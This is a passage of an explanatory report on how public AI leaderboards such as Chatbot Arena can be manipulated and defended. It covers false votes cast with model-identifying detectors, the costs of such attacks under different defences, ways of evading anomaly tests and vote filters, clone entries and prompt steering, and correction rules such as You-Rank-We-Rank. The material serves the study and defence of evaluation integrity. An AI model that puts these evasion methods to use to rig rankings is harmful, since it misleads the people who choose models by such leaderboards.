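Close rankings outside AI are fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team. The most stable AI ranking in the study was MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made the ranking more stable. But MT-bench included only six models, so the gap between the top two may simply have been wider.

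Someone who manipulates an arena from outside cannot delete other people's votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, therefore compared three kinds of change: dropping votes, reversing them and adding new ones. They allowed changes of up to 5% of each dataset and counted how many it took to replace the top model or team:

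| Data | Total | Dropped | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | No change within 5% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | No change within 5% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | No change within 5% |
| Basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it usually has about the same effect as deleting two votes. These numbers can be higher than the minimum needed. For the same Chatbot Arena votes, Huang, Shen and colleagues needed two deletions, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five. For WebDev Arena, the counts were 18 and 179, respectively.

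The last column is the most relevant to false voting, but nine added votes would be hard to cast in practice. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could choose which models met in each new battle. The dataset's 64 models can form 2,016 pairs. If an attacker had to wait for one particular pair each time, and every pair was equally likely, nine votes would take about 18,000 battles. Other pairs would often be nearly as useful, so the real figure should be lower.

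In another test by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, the attacker could not choose the battles and had to push a model across a boundary in the ranking, such as the edge of the top ten, within a sequence of at most 120 battles. Their method used about 74 votes on average, 19% fewer than the 92 used by Min and colleagues' method. These averages are little guide to how many votes a large rise would take, because they include sports data and the models started right beside the boundary.

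Thirty random changes to the Chatbot Arena data barely changed the overall order, so a few careless voters should not worry an operator much. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower model had to finish so far ahead that the two margins of error no longer overlapped. On average this took about 13 times as many changes. For 22nd place in the Chatbot Arena data, the number of reversed votes rose from one to 12. They calculated the margins with a simplified formula that misses some sources of error, so the true number of changes needed may be higher. Still, a reader who ignores differences within the margin of error is much harder to fool than one who looks only at the rank.

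### How well the simulations match today's Arena

All of these studies used old models. The leaders in the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues were 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and even Fleisig and colleagues, who published in November 2026, tested identification on models from 2024 or earlier. The results on scoring should still hold, because the arithmetic does not depend on which models are competing. But today's models could be easier or harder to tell apart, so someone would have to repeat the identification experiments to learn whether those results still hold.

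An outsider also needs sample answers from a model before learning to recognise it. Only people at the company concerned can get these for the unreleased models that companies test on Arena under code names, so outsiders cannot recognise those models and vote for them directly. But when Min and colleagues added five models that their program had never seen to a ranking of 25, their method still did better than target-only voting.

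Attackers gain the most in simulations where they always know the models' names. When Min and colleagues hid the names in half of the battles, the gain from 20,000 battles fell from ten places to between four and six. In a more realistic test, they used their trained program to identify 25 models in a ranking based on about 23,000 votes. The better version of their method gained about five places on average, while target-only voting gained about two, even with perfect identification. Adding 100,000 honest votes to the larger simulation undid little of the damage, reducing the attacker's gain by about one place.

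The simulated attackers mostly faced no defences. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the leaderboard, but only on a site without bot protection and similar defences. Arena already had some of these, so their figure is best read as the number of votes an attack would need if every defence failed.

Nobody has published an experiment with false votes on the live site, so nobody has measured how Arena's staff would react. An attack that takes 45,000 interactions gives them many chances to notice it, and they could remove the votes afterwards, as chart compilers remove irregular sales.

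### Known attacks on live arenas

In January 2025, Arena said in a note published with the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate its leaderboard in this way. Arena was in the best position to know, because it can see which account or connection each vote came from, but it also had an interest in saying so. The statement covers only what Arena had noticed by then, and it is now almost two years old.

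The later simulations do not show whether anyone has attempted an attack since, because they used past votes to estimate what an attack could do, not to look for attackers. The public ranking would not reveal much either, since a small gain could be luck and a sudden rise might mean that people liked a new version.

Buyers, salesmen and shopkeepers exposed much of the rigging of record charts. An attacker working alone with a computer can cast false votes without involving anyone else, so an arena's staff are less likely to hear about those votes from a witness and would have to find them in the voting records.

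## What tests of defences show about screening voters and votes

An arena's staff can make false votes expensive to cast, and they can look for false votes afterwards and remove them. Researchers have tried several ways of finding false votes in records of past voting, but the case for making them expensive rests mostly on calculations.

### What an attack costs

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up the cost of an attack as follows:

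total cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the detector.

An action is a prompt or a vote, and the detector is the program that recognises the target model. If the site allows m actions per account, an attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up, to take N actions.

The detector's estimated cost is based on the fees that AI companies charge for answers. For each prompt, the attacker collects 50 answers from every model, which costs up to $0.128 per commercial model and $0.046 per open one. With ten commercial models and 20 open ones, the total is up to about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts in the experiment.

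The study's simulated attack on first place took 45,000 interactions. The table shows what that attack would cost under different defences. Its values for the cap, the price of an account and the price of solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) are only illustrative, because the study gives no figures for them.

| Defence | Calculation | Total | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
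| None | One account, free actions, $440 detector | $440 | Accounts and actions cost nothing |
| CAPTCHA on every prompt | 45,000 × $0.01 + $440 | $890 | One cent per puzzle |
| Login and a cap of 100 prompts per account | 450 × $5 + $440 | $2,690 | The cap and the $5 account |
| Every prompt must be new | 45,000 × $2.20 | $99,000 | Each prompt needs its own detector |

The largest of these sums would deter a hobbyist, but not necessarily a company that expects a higher rank to bring in customers. The Republican National Committee spent about as much on books around the launch of *Triggered*.

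### Logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs

A login can tie each account to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Honest visitors usually have one of these already, while an attacker has to obtain hundreds. But a login does little unless the site also limits each account's activity, because the attacker could otherwise send all 45,000 prompts from one account. That limit only helps if people can't open new accounts for free.

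Capping prompts per account is far more effective than capping votes. The attack took 45,000 prompts but only 696 votes, so it would require 450 accounts under a cap of 100 prompts each, and only seven under a cap of 100 votes. However, a prompt cap limits the answers that many honest visitors come for.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the cap from honest users' behaviour, for example at the median. In their data, 477,322 users cast an average of 3.5 votes each. Every user voted at least once, so the median cannot be more than six. A cap of six prompts per account would force the attacker to use 7,500 accounts, but it would also turn away the site's most active honest users.

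Rate limits usually apply per hour or per day, so an attacker who takes longer needs fewer accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts a day, 45 accounts could finish the attack in ten days. The delay still helps somewhat, because a model's rank attracts the most attention just after the model launches.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that logins might also change how visitors use the site, because they would no longer feel anonymous. Someone might stop asking about an illness or a problem at work, for instance, and the ranking would then reflect a narrower range of questions.

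CAPTCHAs are a weak defence against anyone willing to pay a commercial service to solve them. If the site asked for one only before each vote, an attacker casting 696 votes would pay about $7, at a cent per puzzle. Honest users would bear much more of the burden. At an assumed ten seconds per puzzle, the 1.67 million votes in the study would have taken volunteers an extra 4,600 hours, and some would have stopped voting.

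### Rejecting repeated prompts

The defence in the table that would cost an attacker the most is a rule that a vote counts fully only if nobody has used the same prompt before. The $99,000 estimate assumes that the site treats a prompt as used even if it ended without a vote. If the site ignored those prompts, the attacker would need new prompts only for the 696 votes, at a cost of about $1,500.

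The estimate also assumes that the attacker has to build a new detector for every prompt, but results from Min and colleagues cast doubt on this. They trained one detector on answers to 4,000 prompts and tested it on answers to new prompts. In a small test on Arena, it identified the right model for 161 of 180 answers to new prompts, compared with 167 of 180 for familiar ones. In a larger test outside Arena, it identified the right model from among 25 candidates 79% of the time.

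At the prices in the cost formula, and with answers of the same length, the training data for those 25 models would cost about $90 to $260. For 300 models, it would cost about $1,100 to $3,100, though the program would probably make more mistakes. The attacker would pay this only once, so a ban on repeated prompts might add thousands of dollars to the cost of an attack, but probably not $99,000. The ban would hardly affect a company that can recognise its own model's answers to any prompt.

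Arena uses a milder rule. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it counts how often each prompt appears, keeps a limited number of votes on the most common 0.5% of prompts and discards the other votes on those prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes. In a dataset the size of the one Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, that would be 167,000 votes, or 240 times the number of false votes in the attack on first place. Most of the removed votes presumably come from honest people who typed a greeting or a popular riddle. Arena has another reason to remove them, since a few very common prompts could otherwise have too much influence on the ranking.

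### Testing a voter's record

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears makes the same choice, to abstain, in nearly all other battles. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that suspends users who make the same choice in 100 battles in a row and discards their next 200 votes. The rule cut the number of places the target gained in the ranking from this simple attack by about 80%. They point out that the attacker can avoid the rule by choosing at random when the target is absent.

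Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a method that can catch random voting. It takes the probability of each vote, judging by how honest users have voted in the past, and multiplies these together to get the probability of the user's whole record. The test statistic is

T = −2 × ln(probability of the whole record),

so a less probable record gives a higher T. The method then generates many imaginary honest voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

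Suppose someone votes in 40 battles, each with a favourite that wins 75% of the time. An honest voter would choose the favourite about 30 times and a random voter about 20 times. Only about one honest voter in 1,700 would choose it 20 times or fewer, so the test would flag the random voter.

The test works much less well among the leading models, where even first place would beat tenth only about 52% of the time. If all battles were that close, the test would need roughly 3,000 votes to have a 50% chance of catching a random voter.

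The test used by Huang, Nasr and colleagues detected random voters, but attackers easily avoided detection by following the public ranking whenever the target was absent. Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own attacks, which use every battle to help the target. It caught the version that recalculates the whole ranking before each vote, but when about a fifth of that attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain. A simpler version, which uses only the published scores, was hard to detect even without normal votes.

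An attacker who votes honestly except when the target model appears leaves very little evidence in any one account. With 129 models, the target appears in about 1.55% of battles, so an account that votes in 100 battles will see it once or twice. If the target is evenly matched with its opponents, honest voters would choose it about half the time anyway, so on average fewer than one of the account's 100 votes is false.

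Even if the staff already suspected a particular model, they would need to see an account choose it about seven times in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation (one half to the seventh power is 0.8%). The account would need about 450 battles to do that. Rate limits make anomaly tests less useful, because a cap that forces the attacker to open 450 accounts also leaves only one or two suspicious votes in each.

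The staff would have to examine accounts in groups. Several hundred accounts that always chose the same model would look suspicious together, but the staff would first need a reason to group them, such as a shared internet connection. Without such a link, the accounts could belong to people who like the model.

Screening can also flag honest users. If an arena tested all 477,322 users at the 1% level, it could flag almost 4,800 honest people. Even if it also caught all 450 of the attacker's accounts, more than 90% of the flagged accounts would be honest. The actual number of false alarms would be lower, because most people cast too few votes to look unusual. The people most at risk would be active users with uncommon needs, such as someone who writes in a language that only a low-ranked model handles well.

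Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for users whose votes always help the same model. An honest person's votes on unrelated models should sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it. They also suggest stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. They tested neither idea, and they acknowledge that manipulation remains hard to detect when attackers spread it across a group or mix it with honest votes.

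Requiring people to vote could also backfire. Honest visitors with no opinion would press a button just to get to the next answer. An attacker who can identify most of the models would have to vote even in battles that don't include the target model, and voting in every battle gained more places per prompt in Min and colleagues' simulations.

### Publishing altered scores

Attackers who copy the public ranking need it to be accurate. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to the published scores while keeping the true ones private. Honest voters judge the answers, so their votes should still fit the true scores, whereas an imitator's votes should fit the altered ones. The arena can compare the two:

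likelihood ratio = probability of the votes under the altered scores / probability of the votes under the true scores.

A high ratio suggests an imitator. In their experiments, more noise exposed more imitators but also moved models further from their true ranks.

The leading models' scores are now so close that adding noise to them would do more harm than good. An arena would have to alter the gap between two models by about 70 points to change the predicted result of an even battle to 60–40. That is nearly three times the gap between first place and twentieth. Noise with a standard deviation of five points would typically change a predicted win rate by only about one percentage point, so exposing an imitator would take a great many votes. Yet the same noise would put two models that are two points apart in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

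Altered scores would also be hard to maintain on a leaderboard that anyone can audit. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data for this purpose, according to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. An attacker could use this code and data to estimate the true scores. Chart compilers did not have to publish a false chart to keep their lists of shops secret.

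### Discarding unlikely votes

Someone with many accounts can keep each of them below suspicion, so Min and colleagues also tried screening votes one at a time. Their filter discards a vote if the losing model had been expected to win with more than a certain probability. The table shows how many places a target gained from 20,000 battles:

| Filter discards upsets when the favourite's expected win rate is above | Voting only for the target | Using all battles, with full recalculation | Using all battles, with published scores only |
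|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Even with the strictest filter, the stronger attacks still gained six or seven places. The filter would be even less effective at the top of today's ranking. It removes votes only when one model has an expected win rate of at least 70%, which requires a lead of about 147 points. No two models in the top 20 are that far apart, so it would remove no false votes from battles between them.

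It would also remove many honest votes. If a favourite wins 75% of its battles against some opponent, a quarter of the honest votes are upsets. The filter would delete all of them, leaving only votes for the favourite. If a model started with an unluckily low score, that score would be hard to correct because the filter would delete the model's best results. A strict filter would probably also have deleted the two surprising losses that decided first place in Huang, Shen and colleagues' study, though nothing suggests that those voters were dishonest.

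### What Arena runs today

In 2025 Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported that Arena already had Cloudflare bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. Arena's current policy mentions none of these measures, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether all voters must now log in. In its FAQ, Arena invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, though it could still have rate limits too high for ordinary visitors to notice.

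Arena has recorded several changes to its screening since then:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for attempts to make a model reveal its identity; the latter make up less than 4% of votes |
| September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters, and removal of repeated prompts in the text-to-image and video arenas |
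| March 2026 | Only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos |
| May 2026 | Votes from battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats begin to count |

The September 2025 filter is the closest to the statistical tests in the studies. Arena says the filter removes people whose votes are arbitrary and do not reflect the quality of the answers. Such tests catch careless or random voters much more easily than attackers who imitate honest voters. Arena has not said how many votes the filter removes or how it performed in tests with known false votes. Publishing the exact thresholds would help attackers, but publishing a success rate from a simulation would reveal much less.

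The video rule addresses a different weakness by limiting each prompt to one person's vote. Arena used to collect video votes on the chat service Discord, where several people could vote on the same pair of videos, so anyone in the group could support a favourite without waiting for a battle that included it.

In May 2026, to collect more votes, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. More honest votes make each false vote count for less. But Arena noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it corrects for both effects when it calculates scores. Honest voters have habits unrelated to quality, and a test for abnormal voting has to allow for them.

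### Why a vote is harder to check than a sale

A record sale leaves evidence, such as a payment, a drop in the shop's stock and, for an online order, a delivery address. Chart compilers often exclude irregular sales on suspicion, but they are asking a factual question about whether a real customer bought the record.

An arena can check that a voter is a person with only one account and that both answers appeared on the screen, but not whether the voter really preferred the answer they chose. Honest people can disagree about the same pair of answers, and there is no equivalent of a sales receipt to prove that a vote was sincere.

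Rigging a sales chart also cost money. At the £1 per single that O'Brien's hired buyer earned, 45,000 actions would have cost £45,000 in fees alone. This expense made secret shop panels useful, because a rigger who didn't know which shops counted had to buy copies everywhere. An arena could keep secret which accounts it counts, but an attacker could cover all of them at little extra cost.

An arena can delete doubtful votes on weaker evidence than a chart compiler should use to delete sales, as long as its mistakes are random. A wrongly deleted sale takes something away from a particular artist, but deleting 10% of honest votes at random only widens an arena's margins of error by about 5%, so a margin of 5 points becomes 5.3. If the wrongly deleted votes come mainly from people who share a language or a taste, the models those people prefer will lose places.

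### Paid and verified voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues doubt that any of these defences could stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire real people to vote. An arena could respond by hiring its own voters and checking who they are. It would then know their qualifications and could control what they are paid for, but the results might not apply to the wider public. The researchers cite an earlier study, for example, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated computer-written text very differently from how school teachers did.

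Money need not be the main obstacle to using paid voters. In September 2026 the leading model had a margin of error of 5 points after about 27,000 votes. Giving each of the top 20 models that many votes would take 270,000 votes in total, because each vote compares two of them. At an assumed 50 cents a vote, this would cost $135,000, which Arena could afford.

The loss of breadth is more serious. If 1,000 panel members cast those votes, each would cast 270. In the data that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, nearly half a million people cast an average of 3.5 votes each and asked their own questions. Arena argues that the best evaluations reflect real-world diversity and experience, not just expert opinion. A panel would ask about fewer things, and its members' shared tastes could bias the ranking in ways that the usual margin of error does not capture.

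A small panel can also be cheap to corrupt, as the British record charts showed. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, 2% of the votes could raise a model by two or three places. If the same held for a panel of 1,000 people who all voted equally often, an attacker would need only about 20 of them. But bribing them would be riskier than running false accounts, because any of them could report it.

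A panel may be more useful as a check on public votes than as a replacement for them. Gallup checked climbing records with shops outside its panel, and an arena could similarly ask a small verified panel to judge a model that was rising quickly. The panel and the public would often disagree for innocent reasons, so a steady difference would be weak evidence of manipulation. But if a model rose sharply among public voters while the panel's opinion of it stayed the same, staff would have reason to examine the accounts behind the rise.

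## What theory and simulation show about weighting votes and limiting entries

An attacker can raise a model's rank without casting false votes, by entering extra models or asking many questions that suit the favoured one. Screening voters does little against this, because the votes are sincere. Researchers have therefore proposed new ways to weight votes and to reduce what providers gain from extra entries.

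### Why an extra candidate can change the winner

In 1784 the French scientist Jean-Charles de Borda published a voting method, now called the Borda count, in which every voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The candidate with the most points wins. Reilly (2002) notes in *Social Choice in the South Seas* that this scoring amounts to a series of pairwise comparisons, since a candidate gets one point for each rival the voter ranks lower.

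Suppose that 100 people choose between A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. Then C enters, and every voter considers C slightly worse than B:

| Voters | Order of preference | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

C's entry gives B an extra point from each of the 100 voters but gives A an extra point from only 60, so B now wins. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, and A would still beat either rival 60–40 in a head-to-head vote.

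Arena voters compare two models at a time and never rank them all. If each pair in the example fights 100 battles, A wins 120, B wins 140 and C wins 40. Bradley–Terry scores are fitted so that each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score means a better predicted chance against every opponent, so when every pair meets equally often, the model with the higher score must also have more wins. Ranking models by score is then the same as ranking them by the Borda count. In the example, B finishes about 53 points above A, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of their battles.

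*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs. Hays and colleagues give a version for a limited number of votes, but warn that it may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others. Arena's reweighting for uneven sampling should bring its ranking closer to a Borda count.

The example works only because the voters disagree. B and C do equally well against A, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even contest between them. But everyone prefers B to C, so no set of three scores can fit all the results.

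### Adding entries

Fleisig and colleagues suspected that arenas had inherited the Borda count's known weaknesses, and tested this on their dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes. For each of the 55 models, they worked out which other model's copies would help it most. They then entered up to ten copies of that other model, gave each the same results as the original and recalculated the ranking. With ten copies, every model's record against the copied model counts eleven times, which helps a model that does unusually well against that opponent.

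The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average of each model's best result was 2.74.

The attacker doesn't need to supply votes, because the arena assigns battles to every new entry and honest visitors judge them. Models in the dataset averaged about 3,600 battles each, so ten copies would collect about 36,000 more. However, the attacker needs a model that performs like the one to be copied. A provider could enter slightly altered versions of its own older models, or rename one that anyone can download, but it could not easily copy a competitor's private model. Since the experiment allowed copies of any model, it probably overstates what most providers could achieve. An operator would also have a good chance of noticing ten similar entries, and the simplest defence that Fleisig and colleagues suggest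 is to refuse them.

They also looked for the same effect in the existing ranking, without any attack. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and compared how the remaining models ranked with and without that family's battles. Including a family could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Some of this was chance, since removing the same number of random battles also moved models, but for several families the effect was larger than random removal could produce. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models are in the arena, even if every provider is honest.

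### Steering the questions

An attacker can steer questions towards a model's strengths without being able to recognise the model. To simulate this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Models gained up to 15 places. One rose from 33rd to 18th with added Hungarian battles, and another from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Ranks began to change with as few as 500 added battles, about 0.5% of the dataset. The same share of Arena's main text leaderboard would be about 25,000 battles.

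Chance may have inflated these gains. The researchers picked each model's best language out of about 40, some with as few as 20 recorded battles. A model with an even chance of winning each battle has about a 6% chance of winning at least 14 out of 20, so many models would have been lucky in some language. Copying those battles repeats the luck, whereas new questions on a live site would produce new answers and votes. Models whose best language had few battles tended to gain more, as one would expect if luck played a part.

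An operator could watch for a flood of Croatian prompts, but an attacker can choose a less obvious category. When Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, models still gained up to 14 places. Skewed prompts can also do harm later if researchers reuse an arena's prompts to test new models.

Adding copies and then skewing the prompts raised one model by 45 places in a field of 55, so it must have started near the bottom and finished near the top. This was an extreme case, since only nine models rose by more than ten places.

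### Counting strong models' wins for more

The Pacific state of Nauru has elected its parliament since 1971 with a modified Borda count, which researchers call the harmonic count. A voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third of a point, and so on. In the example with A, B and C, this would give A 73.3 points, B 70 and C 40, so C's entry would no longer make A lose. A fourth candidate that everyone ranked just below C would bring A down to a tie with B, and a fifth would put B ahead. The harmonic count therefore makes this kind of manipulation harder but does not rule it out.

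Kiribati's members of parliament used ordinary Borda scoring to decide who could stand for president. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found extra candidates and tactical voting effective in Kiribati and much less so in Nauru, which uses the harmonic count. This is only weak evidence for the harmonic count, because Reilly describes a vote within parliament in Kiribati and a public election in Nauru, and a few dozen politicians can coordinate their votes more easily than the general public can.

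Arena visitors don't rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues had to adapt the idea. They first ranked models by how many rivals each one beat head to head. They then gave every win by the model in place r the weight

weight = (1 − β) + β/r

and fitted the Bradley–Terry scores as usual. Setting β to 0 leaves the votes unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies the full harmonic weights. The last column shows how closely the new ranking agreed with the old one, where 1 means an identical order:

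| β | Largest gain from added entries (places) | Average best gain (places) | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues preferred a setting of 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, so the method mainly stops extreme jumps and leaves small ones possible. At 0.5, both the largest and the average gain were lower than under the ordinary method. The best setting could well differ on another arena, since the researchers chose and tested theirs on the same data.

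Reweighting also changes what the scores mean. With β at 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts as 1 and a win by the second as 0.625. If the two models split their battles evenly, after weighting the first would appear to have won 62% of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 82 points. In September 2026 the real gap between first and second place on Arena was two points. An operator could still publish the weighted ranking, but readers could no longer use the scores to predict how often one model would beat another.

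Other researchers have tried giving less weight to entries that resemble one another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a chatbot's answers. They proved that a standard version of the Bradley–Terry method can give noticeably different scores after someone adds a near-copy of an answer. This can happen even with many votes on every pair, if people's tastes differ. Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the range of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so an original and its near-copy share roughly the weight that the original had alone.

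They tested this on descriptions of Paris, using an AI model to play people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. Under the weighted method, the scores hardly moved. To use this approach, an arena would need a measure of how similar two models are, and a provider might be able to alter a copy's style just enough to make it seem different.

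### Giving every group of questions the same weight

Fleisig and colleagues propose countering skewed prompts by sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight, but they did not test this. If an arena had 40 language groups, someone who flooded it with Croatian prompts could not make Croatian count for more than a fortieth of the result.

The drawback is that an attacker can easily control a small group. In a dataset of 100,000 votes, each of the 40 groups would count as much as 2,500 ordinary votes. In a language with only 20 votes, each vote would count as much as 125 ordinary ones, and an attacker could outvote the honest users of that language with a few dozen prompts. British record charts had a similar problem when a copy bought in a reporting shop stood for many copies sold elsewhere. An operator could require a minimum number of votes before a group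 counts, or combine small languages, although speakers of those languages would then have less say.

The choice of groups also affects which model wins. Dividing questions by language favours models that do well in many languages, while dividing them by subject might give poetry the same weight as programming. A provider with a strong programming model would have reason to argue for splitting programming into several groups. Equal weights are no more neutral than weights based on vote counts, since few people would say Scots and English matter equally to someone choosing a chatbot. An operator could instead base the weights on independent figures for how people use AI, which an attacker could not change by sending prompts.

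Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version that needs no fixed groups. It measures how similar the prompts and answers are, so that each additional vote on a similar question adds less. They acknowledge that this may take a lot of computation, and they present it only as a theoretical proposal. The operator would still have to decide what makes two questions similar.

### Why clones help when every vote is honest

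The weighting methods above mostly deal with disagreement among voters. Entering several copies of a model would help a provider even if all voters had the same tastes, because each copy's score depends partly on luck and the provider can advertise the highest one. Providers who privately test many versions benefit from the same luck, but the copies all appear on the public leaderboard.

The size of the advantage depends on the margin of error. If scores have a margin of error of 10 points at 95% confidence, the higher-scoring of two equally good copies of a model will on average score about 3 points too high, and the highest-scoring of five about 6 points too high. In September 2026, the fifth-placed model on Arena had a score of 1499 with a margin of 10. Six more points would have put it level with second place.

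Hays and colleagues give a simpler illustration. If n providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1 in n chance of finishing first. A provider that enters k copies raises its chance to k/(k + n − 1). With ten providers, five copies raise the chance from 10% to 36%, and ten copies raise it to 53%.

A clone also competes with other models, so its battles can raise or lower their scores. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect is small when there are many models and many votes on each pair. Under those conditions, another clone helps any provider that has a reasonable but not near-certain chance of winning a leaderboard it cares about. The advantage disappears only with an unlimited number of votes, when luck no longer affects the scores.

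A simulation of honest votes tested how much clones would help in practice, using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained most. The best models gained little, partly because they had few places left to climb.

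### You-Rank-We-Rank

An operator must recognise clones before it can ban them. Hays and colleagues point out that the operator may be unable to inspect a private model's internals, and that a provider could change a copy slightly to escape detection. They propose a rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that works without knowing which models are clones.

Each provider submits a list of its own models in order from best to worst. The arena fits the Bradley–Terry scores as usual and then corrects them:

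corrected score = the lowest of the model's own score and the scores of all models its provider listed above it.

Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model and lists the first as better. If the first scores 1500 and the second scores 1510, the arena lowers the second's score to 1500. If the first scores 1510 and the second 1500, both scores stand. The provider has to say which copy is better before it knows which will be lucky, so it picks the luckier one only half the time. Its best corrected score averages 1505, the same as it could expect from a single copy.

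Under the rule, a provider can provably gain very little by doing anything other than entering each of its distinct models once, whatever order it submits. The most it could gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair, so four times as many votes halve the limit. Clones also help less as votes accumulate, even without the rule. In the simulations, average gains from clones were close to zero even on leaderboards with few votes, though a few models still rose by up to about two places because the clones' battles shifted other scores.

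The proof assumes that all voters follow one Bradley–Terry model, that every pair receives the same number of votes, and that providers care about coming first on particular leaderboards. It also assumes that all the models enter at the same time, but real models enter at different times. Hays and colleagues describe how a provider could exploit this by entering one copy, waiting for its score, and then adding another at the top of its list, repeating the process until a copy scores well by chance. An operator would need rules about when a provider may change its list. The operator would also need to know which entries belong to the same provider, since a company could avoid the correction by entering copies through a second company.

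If the providers' lists are correct, the rule also makes the ranking more accurate. It provably cannot increase the largest error in any model's score. In simulations, the ranking also moved closer to the true order, even when the lists contained a fair number of mistakes. The benefit disappeared only when correcting the lists would have taken about as many swaps of neighbouring models as there were models in the arena.

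Providers may have a reason to list their models in a false order. Suppose a company has a private model and a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. Neither can win overall, but the weaker one could lead the ranking of downloadable models. If the company truthfully lists the private model first and that model gets an unlucky score of 1440, the arena will cut the downloadable model's score from 1450 to 1440. The company can avoid this cut by listing the downloadable model first.

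The correction can only lower scores, so a false list cannot lift a model above the score its votes produced. But it can keep the score of the provider's better model too low, however many votes come in. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction only when two models' margins of error overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the models, the arena would ignore the provider's list.

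They also suggest correcting scores separately within each leaderboard, so that a private model could no longer lower the score of a downloadable model from the same provider on a list that excludes private models. They proved that a provider that enters each model once would then do best by submitting the true order, however few votes there are. However, two models could appear in opposite orders on the main leaderboard and a specialised one, which might confuse readers.

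An honest provider may not know which of its models people will prefer. Private tests on the arena can help it find out, and Hays and colleagues see no unfair advantage in this if the arena collects new votes after release.

### Rankings for users who disagree

You-Rank-We-Rank limits the effect of luck, but it still produces one ranking for everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a June 2026 proposal by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, examines what happens when large groups want different things. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three models are the three the minority likes least.

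Haghtalab and colleagues would require every top-k list to pass a test called local stability. The list fails if more than 1/k of users prefer some model outside it to every model on it. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the list would have to change, for instance by replacing one of the three with f.

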